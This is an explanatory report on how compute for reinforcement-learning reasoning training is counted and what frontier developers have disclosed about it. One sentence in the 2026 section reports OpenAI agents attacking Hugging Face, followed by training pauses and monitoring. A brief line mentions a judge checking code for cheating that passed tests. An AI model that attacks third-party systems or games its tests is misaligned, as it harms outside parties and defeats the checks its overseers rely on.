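# How much compute goes into reinforcement-learning reasoning training for frontier AI models, and how little is publicly known

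## What reasoning training is and how its compute is counted

Developers now train large language models in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text and code. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has had little practice at working through hard problems. The second stage, reasoning training, supplies that practice through a form of reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems in mathematics, programming and other fields, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI progress, credits OpenAI's o1-preview, released in late 2024, with popularizing the term "reasoning model".

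Outsiders want to know how much compute reasoning training takes mainly because growth in training compute has driven much of the progress in AI, and a stage that is still small has room to grow quickly. No closed frontier developer appears to have published the amount in absolute units, and the best-documented case remains R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The question hardly arose a few years ago. *Inverse Scaling*, a 2023 study of tasks on which larger models do worse, left compute used after pre-training out of its estimates, describing it as hard to estimate and only a small fraction of the total.

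### Counting pre-training

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Pre-training costs about

6 × N × T FLOP,

where N is the number of active parameters in the model and T the number of tokens it trains on. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *CWM* (2025), the technical report on an open model for writing code, spells out the derivation. In the forward pass, which computes the model's prediction, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, costs about twice that, because it needs gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs.

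The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only some of their parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion per token. With its 23.8 trillion pre-training tokens, the rule gives about 3.3e24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give a figure 21 times too high.

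### One step of reinforcement learning

In each cycle of reasoning training, the software draws a batch of tasks from a pool, and the current model generates several attempts, called rollouts, at each task. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, put the number of rollouts per question at anywhere from a few to hundreds. A grader scores every rollout, the software updates the model's weights, and the machines that generate text load the new weights before the next cycle.

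One common public recipe for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1. As Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *TAILROLL*, the model writes n responses to each of B prompts, the software normalizes each response's reward against those of the other responses to the same prompt, and the update raises the probability of the responses that scored higher. If all n responses earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, also requires running a second network, called a critic, to predict future reward. In mid-2025, Patel and AJ expected the large laboratories to keep using private variants of this older method, so formulas that fit GRPO may not fit those laboratories' training.

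Scoring can take a little compute or a lot. A short program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one. For code, the grader runs tests. Another language model scores the response against a rubric when there is no single right answer. Tasks that involve tools also need an environment, such as a sandboxed computer where the model can run commands. Patel and AJ note that most environments run on servers without GPUs.

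Beam gives an idea of the scale. Reflection filtered a pool of several million tasks down to nearly one million and generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks, on the order of a hundred attempts per task. About 110,000 rollouts were in progress at once. The run was asynchronous, meaning that rollouts were generated while the model was being updated, so the trainer received tokens from a version of the model that was on average five updates old.

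### Counting reinforcement learning

Generating text takes only forward passes, at 2N per token. Updating the weights takes a forward and a backward pass, at 6N per token. So:

RL FLOP ≈ 2N × (tokens generated) + 6N × (tokens trained on) + scoring and tool environments.

If the developer trains once on everything the model generates, the first two terms come to 8N per token. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that an inference engine generates each sequence and a separate training engine then processes it again, so the two terms are added. Reiner Pope, chief executive of the chip start-up MatX, instead gave a range of 2 to 6 FLOP per parameter per token on the Dwarkesh Podcast, depending on whether the developer trains on the rollout. His upper figure allows for one forward pass, while the 8N count includes two. Many recipes also run each rollout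 through a frozen reference model to keep the trained model from drifting too far from the reference. This adds another 2N, and *sGPO* (2026) gives a total of 10N for such recipes.

These differences are modest. Discarded rollouts can cause larger errors in the simple rule. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter agent in which the software dropped every group of rollouts that had all earned the same reward. Generation then made up 89% of the compute, compared with 25% if the model had trained on every token. By the formula, 89% implies that about 24 tokens were read or written during generation for each token trained on. A developer who published only the number of tokens trained on would leave out most of the compute used in such a run.

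Some sampling also happens before training begins. The *sGPO* recipe has the model try every question eight times to judge the question's difficulty. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) starts from correct solutions collected in advance, and if it takes R attempts to get one, the compute count includes the tokens from all R attempts.

The number of rollouts is also a poor guide to compute. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, which generates text with slightly altered weights and never runs a backward pass. The evolution runs used 90,000 rollouts each and the GRPO runs 19,200, yet GRPO used 1.2 to 1.3 times as many operations in total because its rollouts were longer and each token took five times as many operations.

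Long contexts also break the rule, because a model's attention mechanism relates each token to the earlier ones, so the compute per token grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* could omit this term because the contexts it studied were short relative to the width of the models. Reasoning models write at far greater length. Reflection allowed Beam up to 256,000 tokens of output in its tests. For the 8-billion-parameter model in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), attention adds 29% to the compute for the weights at a length of 8,192 tokens. The convention in *CWM* halves that to 14%, because a token attends only to the tokens before it. Even on the lower count, attention in that model would take more compute than all the weights together at 65,536 tokens. Designers can reduce attention compute by limiting how far back layers look, as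 in Beam, where five of every six attention layers look back only 512 tokens.

Scoring the model's answers also takes compute. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that reward evaluation and the reference model together typically take under 15% of training time for reasoning models. The share is much larger in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), which trains a small model to suggest ideas to a second, frozen model and rewards it by how well the second model then does. Scoring one problem takes 1,024 answers from the frozen model and 1,024 calls to a judge, which together take up about 94% of each training step. Published compute counts often leave out some or all of the scoring. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* omits its judge calls, and *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026) omits all reward computation, including running code. Reflection used a model as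 an additional judge to look for cheating in code that had passed its tests, so a frontier-style run on programming tasks may use more compute for scoring than *RollPacker*'s figure suggests.

### Utilization

FLOP measure arithmetic, and converting them to machine time requires knowing the utilization, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) defines utilization as the model's FLOP per second divided by the combined peak FLOP per second of all the chips.

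Utilization tends to be lower in RL than in pre-training, partly because the model has to generate text. It produces one token at a time, and for each token the arithmetic units must wait while the chip fetches the weights and the stored context from memory. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) works through a case in which a chip uses 80% of its memory bandwidth but only 12% of its peak arithmetic speed. Output tokens cost three to five times as much as input tokens, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a set of study cards for Pope's lecture, infers from this that utilization in generation is about a fifth of that in reading a prompt. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) assumes a smaller gap, 30% against 45% on Nvidia's H100.

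The other reason is that a few rollouts run far longer than the rest, leaving the chips that finish early idle. Gholipour and colleagues found that generation took 50 to 76% of each training step across their workloads and that chips sat idle for 17 to 57% of that time. Letting the trainer work on older data did not help, and on one workload the idle fraction rose from 17% to 27%. They used models of 14 and 32 billion parameters and only a few inference engines, so the exact numbers may differ at a large laboratory. *APRIL* (2025) puts generation higher, at more than 90% of total runtime.

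Reported utilization figures can mislead. Chips calculate faster in low-precision number formats, so a job's utilization depends on which format's peak speed it is measured against. Epoch AI uses a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second for Nvidia's H800 in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.513e15 in 8-bit, so a job at 30% of the first is at about 20% of the second. A more serious problem affects the utilization figure from VERL, a widely used software framework for RL. It covers only the weight updates, as *Planner-R1* (2025) points out, and omits generation, which is the slow part of the work.

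Outside estimates therefore rest on assumed ranges. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 15 to 35% for pre-training and 5 to 20% for RL in its main text, but 1 to 10% for RL in its appendix. The two RL ranges overlap only between 5 and 10%, which suggests that people outside the laboratories can't estimate the RL figure precisely.

### One run, two shares

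A hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters pre-trains on 30 trillion tokens, then generates 1 trillion rollout tokens in RL and trains on each of them once. There is no reference model, and scoring takes no compute. Pre-training takes 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion = 9e24 FLOP. RL takes 8 × 50 billion × 1 trillion = 4e23 FLOP.

Suppose the chips have a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second, and the developer reaches 35% utilization in pre-training and 10% in RL. One chip then completes 1.26e18 FLOP an hour in pre-training and 3.6e17 in RL. The table also uses a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which is within Epoch AI's assumed range of $1.50 to $3.00.

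| Unit | Pre-training | RL | RL-to-pre-training ratio | RL's share of the two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 9e24 | 4e23 | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| GPU-hours | 7.1 million | 1.1 million | 16% | 13% |
| Dollars | $14.3 million | $2.2 million | 16% | 13% |

RL therefore accounts for 4% of the same run's arithmetic and 13% of its machine time. The last two columns also differ from each other, because a ratio of r corresponds to a share of r/(1+r). The ratio and the share are nearly equal when RL is small and diverge as it grows. If a company uses as much compute for RL as for pre-training, the ratio is 100% and the share is 50%.

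The 10% utilization assumed for RL covers both generation and updates. Updates account for three quarters of the RL FLOP here. If they run at 30%, generation would have to run at only about 3% to bring the whole stage down to 10%. Generation would then take three quarters of the time, close to the top of the range that Gholipour and colleagues measured. If generation ran at 8%, the whole stage would reach about 18%. If the whole stage ran at 1%, the bottom of Epoch AI's appendix range, the same number of operations would take 11 million GPU-hours, more than pre-training.

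### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

Each unit suits a different question. FLOP can be compared across chips and years, and researchers use them to study how ability grows with training. GPU-hours measure how much of a company's hardware a training stage occupies and for how long, and dollars measure what the stage cost the company. In Epoch AI's equation, FLOP divided by the product of peak chip speed and utilization gives chip time, which is multiplied by the hourly price to get dollars.

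Developers who disclose anything tend to disclose hardware and time, and converting these to FLOP requires a utilization rate. Reflection's 10,500 chips over four weeks come to at most about 7 million GPU-hours of RL. Reflection reports 21% utilization for Beam's pre-training, but that rate may not apply to RL. The assumed rate can change the estimate considerably. Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours of RL for its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model, which Epoch AI converted to 1.5e23 FLOP by assuming 30% utilization, while warning that the rate for RL could differ. At 10% utilization, the estimate would be 5e22 FLOP.

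Dollar figures include costs that have no FLOP count, such as servers that host tool environments and fees for experts who write tasks. They also depend on the price a company has negotiated for its chips.

### What a count may include

Even with perfect data on every machine, two honest accountants could report different totals for "reasoning training", because the term has no agreed boundary.

Supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes just before RL, trains the model on worked solutions at 6N FLOP per token. In one experiment in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, fine-tuning took 2.43e19 FLOP and the RL after it took 1.20e19, so including fine-tuning makes the count about three times as large. Some developers also add a mid-training stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. Beam's mid-training used checked solutions to programming and science problems,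 and could be counted as either pre-training or reasoning training.

The worked solutions often come from another model, and it takes compute both to train that model and to generate the synthetic data. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Nvidia did this when it fine-tuned Llama-Nemotron on output from DeepSeek-R1. Nvidia's total excludes the compute used to train R1, though Llama-Nemotron benefited from that training.

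Specialist models pose a similar problem. Reflection trained separate experts, one for agentic tasks and one for alignment, and merged them into Beam by distillation. Beam's RL compute could be counted as that of the largest expert, or as the total for all the experts plus the merging. Either count is defensible if the developer says which one it is giving.

Counts of training compute differ most by whether they include only the final training run, which produces the released model, or also the small-scale experiments, failed runs and unreleased models that preceded it. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, respectively, over roughly the following year. These figures measure spending on pre-training and post-training together. Final runs probably account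 for a larger share of the actual FLOP, since experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. No such breakdown exists for RL alone, though developers may need many parallel trials to find out which tasks and reward schemes work. Laws that set compute thresholds have their own rules for what to count. Companies that discuss their training compute seldom say what they include, and Epoch AI, discussing OpenAI's claim of a tenfold increase from o1 to its successor o3, said it did not know how OpenAI measures training compute.

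## What the closed laboratories have said about their reinforcement-learning compute

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each made public statements about how much compute goes into RL. Most of these statements are ratios that compare one model with another, or RL with pre-training. A ratio can show how fast RL compute is growing, but you can only convert it to FLOP if you know how much compute at least one of the runs used.

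### OpenAI's o1 chart, September 2024

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), traces the company's first convincing results with reasoning models to mid-2023 and a project called RLSlow. The public got its first evidence about compute on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) includes two scatter plots of o1's accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The first plots accuracy against training compute, and the second against test-time compute, which the finished model uses to work out its answers. Both compute axes are logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the compute, and neither axis has units.

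The training chart therefore shows accuracy climbing fairly smoothly as compute multiplies, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how many FLOP any point on it represents. Anyone with access to o1 could check the final accuracy by giving the model the exam, but outsiders have no similar way to check the compute. The philosopher Toby Ord later used the chart in forecasting how far RL can go.

In the text beside the charts, OpenAI equates "more reinforcement learning" with train-time compute, so the axis probably leaves out pre-training. The company did not say whether the axis includes compute for grading or discarded rollouts, or why it has no units. OpenAI named competitive advantage as one reason for hiding o1's raw chains of thought from users, and the same motive could explain the missing units. It also described a second model, which it started from o1 and trained further on programming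 for an international contest, but gave no compute figure for the extra training.

### Amodei's dollar figures, January 2025

About a week after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave rough figures for RL spending in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that this spending was "small for all players" and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough to get huge gains. He added that companies were working quickly to increase it to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

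These figures are unusual because they are absolute amounts, in dollars. Epoch AI offers a way to convert them to FLOP. DeepSeek pre-trained V3, the base model for R1, with about 3e24 FLOP for around $6 million, or roughly 5e17 FLOP per dollar. At that rate, $0.1 million to $1 million buys 5e22 to 5e23 FLOP. If RL ran at a third of pre-training's utilization, $1 million would buy less than 2e23 FLOP.

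Epoch AI could not tell whether Amodei's amounts described a particular model or were a general illustration. He knew what Anthropic spent but presumably had to guess at his competitors' budgets, and he acknowledged that outsiders can't determine everything about DeepSeek's models. He was also using the essay to defend US export controls on chips and play down R1 as an engineering achievement. A cheap RL stage helps that argument, since it would mean that several companies could produce such a model for the time being.

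Amodei also said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from before the turn to reasoning training, cost "a few $10M's" to train. If a company had spent $1 million on RL for a model of that cost, the RL would have cost a few percent as much as the pre-training. Amodei did not say that Anthropic had done this.

Amodei's word "small" is probably the most reliable part of his statement, because it would hold even if the dollar amounts were off by a factor of ten. Epoch AI drew a similarly loose conclusion, that Amodei believed no company had yet spent anywhere near hundreds of millions of dollars on the reinforcement-learning stage. At V3's rate, that much money would have bought more than 1e26 FLOP.

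### The o3 chart, April 2025

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and its launch livestream showed a new version of the AIME chart, in which the final o3 has ten times the training compute of the final o1. According to Epoch AI, the presenters did not explain the chart beyond what was on the screen. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches o3 and o4-mini AI models that think with images* cites two OpenAI researchers as saying that training compute was over 10 times that of previous versions. VentureBeat applies this to both models released that day, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI's written announcement (2025) discusses the increase only for o3.

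"Training compute" on the axis could mean all of training or only the RL stage. If it meant all of training, the jump in total compute to o3 would have been one of the biggest between successive models. Epoch AI gives two reasons for interpreting it as reasoning training alone.

The first comes from the bottom of the chart. The earliest version of o1 shown there used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on AIME. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model when o1 was released, averaged 12% on the 2024 exam. If o3 had taken 1e26 FLOP in total, which was near the frontier, the earliest o1 would have taken 1e22 FLOP, including pre-training. That is about a three-hundredth of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, and a model with so little training would be very unlikely to beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics. But if the axis covers only RL, the low score came from a fully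 pre-trained model that had just begun its reasoning training, which is plausible.

Epoch AI's second reason is that a chart whose axis included pre-training would have been odd and expensive to produce. OpenAI would have had to take many versions of o1 whose pre-training was far from finished and teach each of them to reason.

OpenAI's wording also supports the narrower reading. In the announcement, under a heading about scaling reinforcement learning, OpenAI described retracing the scaling path "this time in RL" and adding an order of magnitude. The combined evidence for this reading is strong, though OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed it.

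On the chart, the final o3 used ten times the RL compute of the final o1, which used about a thousand times that of the earliest plotted version of o1. If the o1 points are checkpoints from a single run, o1 had reached 25% after about a thousandth of its RL compute.

A tenfold increase in compute can also come from a larger model, more rollouts or longer ones. OpenAI reported an extra order of magnitude in both training compute and "inference-time reasoning". If o3's rollouts in training were ten times as long as o1's, its training could have used ten times the compute on the same number of attempts. The increase therefore need not mean ten times as many problems or updates.

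### xAI and Grok 4, July 2025

xAI made the boldest claim when it launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) states that the company used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, to run RL "at pretraining scale". It adds that new infrastructure and algorithms made training six times as compute-efficient, and that the run used more than ten times as much compute as before.

A slide at the launch illustrated the first of these claims by showing RL compute beside pre-training compute at about the same size. This is the closest any of the three companies has come to publishing an RL-to-pre-training ratio, which would be about 100% if the slide is read literally. Judging from Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), a rough machine transcript of the event, the presenters did not say the two were equal when they introduced the model, but talked about growth from one model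 to the next.

The written phrase "pretraining scale" fits several ratios, because it could refer to the number of GPUs working at once, total GPU-hours, or FLOP. If xAI meant GPU-hours, and its chips ran at 35% utilization in pre-training and 10% in RL, then RL used only 29% as many FLOP as pre-training, or 22% of the combined total. If xAI meant only that the RL cluster was as large as the pre-training cluster, the ratio would also depend on how long RL ran, which xAI did not disclose.

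It is also unclear what the tenfold increase is measured against. xAI wrote only of "more compute than had been used previously". The Information's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* took this as a comparison of Grok 4's RL with Grok 3's. Buntz (2025), in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*, reports that co-founder Jimmy Ba said on stage that Grok 4 used ten times more RL compute than any rival model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had published no figures on which Ba could base that claim, so it was presumably a guess. If both multiples were exactly ten, Grok 3 would already have used as much RL compute as the rival model that used the most.

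In a third comparison, Elon Musk said that xAI had increased training tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4, so that Grok 4 had a hundred times the training of Grok 2. A colleague then pointed out that there are two types of training compute. The first increase was in pre-training and the second was in RL, so multiplying them does not give the growth in the total. If Grok 4's pre-training compute matched Grok 3's and its RL compute grew to equal that amount, its total would be 20 times Grok 2's pre-training compute.

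| Model | Pre-training (units) | RL (units) | Total (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Grok 3 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Grok 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Pre-training and RL each grew tenfold, yet Grok 4's total is only 20 times Grok 2's and less than twice Grok 3's. If pre-training stayed the same, RL would have to take 900 units, nine times as much as pre-training, for the total to reach 100 times Grok 2's. Under these assumptions, Musk's hundredfold figure can't describe total compute if RL and pre-training were equal in size, as the slide shows. The assumption about pre-training may be wrong, because Musk said that xAI had built Grok 4 on version six of its foundation model and didn't explain how that version related to Grok 3.

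xAI supplied little that could settle these questions. Its announcement includes a chart of accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with a horizontal axis labelled only "Compute". The chart also has a label for test-time compute, so distances along the axis may not all measure training. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, a news item published after the launch, notes that xAI had not yet released a model card or described how it built the model. Epoch AI has estimated Grok 4's total compute from outside, but such an estimate still has to make an assumption about the split between the stages.

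It seems safe to conclude that xAI greatly increased its RL compute and wanted people to think of it as comparable to pre-training. The exact figure of 100% may be correct, but one slide from a launch event is weak evidence for it. The event was meant to sell the product, and xAI had just built a very large cluster, so it had reason to present heavy use of that cluster as an advantage.

### Statements from 2026

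By 2026, safety had become another reason for OpenAI to discuss its RL runs in public. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its "largest planned frontier RL run" remained on hold while it carried out smaller training runs and evaluations. The hold lasted until August 28, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*.

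In the August announcement, OpenAI does not give the run's size in FLOP, GPU-hours, dollars or tokens, or compare it with an earlier run or with pre-training. The word "largest" confirms that OpenAI plans RL runs of different sizes and ranks them, but the run could have been twice as large as any before it or a hundred times as large.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had begun to require automated monitoring of all RL that involves tools, for models at least as capable as its earlier Sol. It estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with large variation between workloads. In RL, that inference is the generation of rollouts. In a run that trains once on every token, monitoring would add about 5% to the total FLOP and, going by the generation times that Gholipour and colleagues measured, around 10 to 15% to machine time. OpenAI would now have to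 specify whether any RL total it gives includes monitoring.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, comes closer to a measurement. It covers the GPUs that OpenAI allocated to a set of RL workloads over the summer, split between Astra-class models (Astra is its new flagship) and all others. On August 7, OpenAI imposed stricter security rules on Astra after finding early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. Measured in GPUs, the rise offset about 85% of the fall.

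OpenAI reported these changes only as percentages, but they are enough to estimate how the GPUs were divided. If the other classes' 17.2% gain equals 85% of the GPUs that Astra-class models lost in their 59.2% fall, the other classes must have started with about 2.9 times as many GPUs as Astra (0.85 × 59.2 / 17.2). Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the GPUs in these workloads before the new rules and a little over a tenth a week later, while the total fell by only about 2%.

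These figures are a poor guide to the compute used to train Astra. OpenAI had already shut down and then restricted its training environments on July 20, so Astra's allocation in early August was below normal. Measured by GPU allocation, most Astra-class RL from then until August 6 was for testing safety and security improvements. The workloads also include experiments that were not part of the final training run. Still, the figures show that OpenAI tracks GPUs for RL by class of model, so it could publish at least a GPU-hour figure.

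On the same day, Pachocki described AI as the result of repeating a simple optimization step on a "hard-to-imagine amount of compute". He didn't give a figure or separate RL from pre-training. OpenAI has also published a series of log-perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text, but these mainly concern pre-training.

xAI, which changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026, released Grok 4.6 in August. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a longer initial training run than for the previous model, then supervised fine-tuning, then RL. The longer run used an AI-generated dataset intended to improve reasoning. This makes it harder to compare Grok 4.6 with Grok 4 even in principle, because some of the work of teaching the model to reason had moved into a stage that most people would count as pre-training.

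### Linking the ratios together

These statements differ a good deal in quality, which is a reason not to combine them into a single chain of comparisons, even though each gives the size of one run relative to another.

| Statement | What it gives | Unit | What it counts | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on o1, 2024 | A curve | None | RL, from the wording | Final accuracy |
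| Amodei, 2025 | Rough amounts | Dollars | The RL stage, companies in general | Nothing directly |
| OpenAI on o3, 2025 | 10 times o1 | None | Very probably RL | Final accuracy |
| xAI on Grok 4, 2025 | Over 10 times earlier compute; RL "at pretraining scale" | None, apart from the size of the cluster | RL, with an unclear comparison | Final accuracy |
| OpenAI on Astra, 2026 | Percentage changes over a week | GPU allocation | Selected RL workloads, including experiments | Nothing directly |

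The chain of comparisons has to start from a model whose RL compute outsiders can estimate, usually R1. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 6e23 FLOP for R1's reasoning training. Amodei wrote that R1 and o1 "appear to be at similar scale", which would put o1 at about 6e23 FLOP as well. Ten times that gives 6e24 FLOP for o3, twice what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. If o3 had the most RL compute of any rival model when xAI launched Grok 4, and Ba's comparison was right, Grok 4's RL would have used 6e25 FLOP. These figures are plausible, because the largest training runs at the time of o3 exceeded 1e26 FLOP in total.

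Their plausibility is weak evidence, though, because a wide range of other numbers would also be plausible. The link between R1 and o1 is the weakest. Amodei was describing two competitors' models, and by "scale" he may have meant the size of the models or the overall effort. Epoch AI thinks o1 is probably the larger model, since it costs much more to run, and a larger model uses more FLOP per token. OpenAI may also have trained more or less efficiently than DeepSeek. Similar benchmark scores don't show that the two models used similar amounts of RL compute, because Nvidia and Microsoft got strong results from much smaller RL stages after fine-tuning on other models' reasoning.

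Any error in the starting estimate for o1 carries through to the estimate for Grok 4, which is 2e25 FLOP if o1 used a third as much RL compute as R1 and 3e26 if o1 used five times as much. The ratios add more uncertainty, since "ten times" and "an order of magnitude" are round numbers. If each could mean anything from 7 to 15, their product could be anything from 49 to 225.

One absolute compute figure from OpenAI for o1, with a description of what it counted, would remove most of this uncertainty for o3. It would help less with Grok 4, where the comparison is in doubt. It would not help with Astra, because OpenAI's 2026 percentages compare Astra only with other workloads running in the same weeks, not with o1 or o3.

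## What published technical reports disclose

Developers that release a model's weights, or that build on another company's base model, tend to publish more about their training than OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Some give GPU-hours or dollar costs, and others give the number of training steps and rollouts, which outsiders can use to work out FLOP. The figures range from RL that took less than a ten-thousandth of pre-training compute to post-training that took more compute than pre-training.

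Comparing GPU-hours as FLOP requires a common conversion rate. Epoch AI's main utilization range for RL is 5 to 20%. Applied to the 16-bit peak of an H800 or H100, that range gives 1.8e17 to 7.1e17 FLOP per GPU-hour.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published its training hours that September, when the research appeared in *Nature*. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports the compute in hours on Nvidia's H800 GPUs. DeepSeek used 101,000 GPU-hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason through RL alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. It used another 5,000 to create data for supervised fine-tuning and 41,000 to train R1 itself. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

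Both training figures are based on 512 chips running about 198 hours for R1-Zero and about 80 hours for R1. DeepSeek also says R1's training took "about 4 days", which would be about 49,000 GPU-hours, so the total could be about 5% too low.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts the pre-training of V3, R1's base model, at 2.66 million H800-hours, based on 14.8 trillion training tokens at about 180,000 hours per trillion. R1-Zero took 3.8% as many GPU-hours as pre-training, and all three parts together took 5.5%.

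The ratio is lower in FLOP than in GPU-hours. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so its pre-training took about 3.3e24 FLOP, or 35% utilization of the GPUs' 16-bit peak. If R1-Zero's training ran at 5 to 20% utilization, it took 1.8e22 to 7.2e22 FLOP, or 0.5 to 2.2% of V3's pre-training compute.

DeepSeek's training settings help narrow this range. In the main text of the *Nature* article, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts at each question, for a total of 5.3 million rollouts. Rollouts were limited to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that, so the run produced at most 211 billion tokens. DeepSeek's recipe includes a reference model, which brings the count to 10 FLOP per parameter per token. At that maximum number of tokens, the run would have taken 7.8e22 FLOP, excluding attention.

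Utilization of 20% would have required rollouts averaging more than 36,000 tokens, close to the limit throughout training. An average of about 9,000 tokens would give 5%. Guo and colleagues describe the model as generating "hundreds to thousands of tokens" of reasoning, so utilization was probably about 5% or lower. R1-Zero's compute would then be around 2e22 FLOP or less, far below the 6e23 FLOP for R1 that began the chain of comparisons from o1 to Grok 4.

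Whether R1-Zero belongs in R1's total depends partly on definition. DeepSeek trained R1 separately, starting again from the V3 base model. It fine-tuned that model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, ran a first stage of RL, fine-tuned again on a mixture of reasoning and other data, and finished with a second RL stage of 1,700 steps. Counting only the run that produced the released model gives 41,000 GPU-hours, some of which may have gone to fine-tuning. DeepSeek includes R1-Zero in R1's total, which is reasonable because the company used reasoning that R1-Zero had produced to train other models.

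The scores at each stage also suggest that most of the improvement in reasoning over V3 came from R1-Zero's run. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and the finished R1 reached only 79.8%. R1's own training mainly made the model more useful to people. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of general answers, R1 scored 87.6 and R1-Zero scored 24.7. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored slightly lower than R1-Zero.

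The total of 147,000 GPU-hours leaves out some of the work behind R1. DeepSeek first tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, but does not report the hours for those experiments. It also had V3 judge each candidate pair of answers four times, then trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs. The cost table has no separate entry for the reward-model work or for failed runs.

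### Small RL stages and larger ones

Nvidia spent 140,000 H100-hours on RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, close to DeepSeek's total for R1. The same conversion gives 2.5e22 to 1.0e23 FLOP. Nvidia built the model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4e25 FLOP to pre-train, 12 times as much as V3, so RL used only 0.06 to 0.25% as much compute as pre-training. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia generated the rollouts in an 8-bit format and updated the weights in a 16-bit one. Using the chip's 8-bit peak for generation, which is twice as high, would raise the RL estimate, but it would still be below 1% of pre-training compute.

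The RL stage of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning ran for 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem. This comes to 46,080 rollouts, fewer than 1% of R1-Zero's. Epoch AI estimated from the middle of a graph that rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, which gives a total of 460 million tokens and 4e19 FLOP. That figure assumes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and assuming 8 gives 5e19. Either way, RL used less than 0.01% as much compute as pre-training. Phi-4-reasoning had already been fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, which left less for it to learn through RL.

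In its 2025 technical report on M1, MiniMax reported that the full RL run took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs and cost $534,700 in rental fees. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours, 1.8 times R1's total.

DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that its post-training budget exceeded 10% of the cost of pre-training. That budget covers all post-training, not only reinforcement learning. If V3.2's pre-training took at least as many H800-hours as V3's, the post-training budget was more than 266,000 H800-hours. R1 and R1-Zero together took 5.5% of V3's pre-training hours, so DeepSeek's ratio seems to have roughly doubled or more within a year.

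### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its own programming agents on top of existing base models. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) says that the company scaled RL "20x further" than for its first model, Composer 1, starting from the same pre-trained model. It also says that post-training took more compute than pre-training the base model. This is more definite than xAI's claim about Grok 4, because Cursor states which amount is larger.

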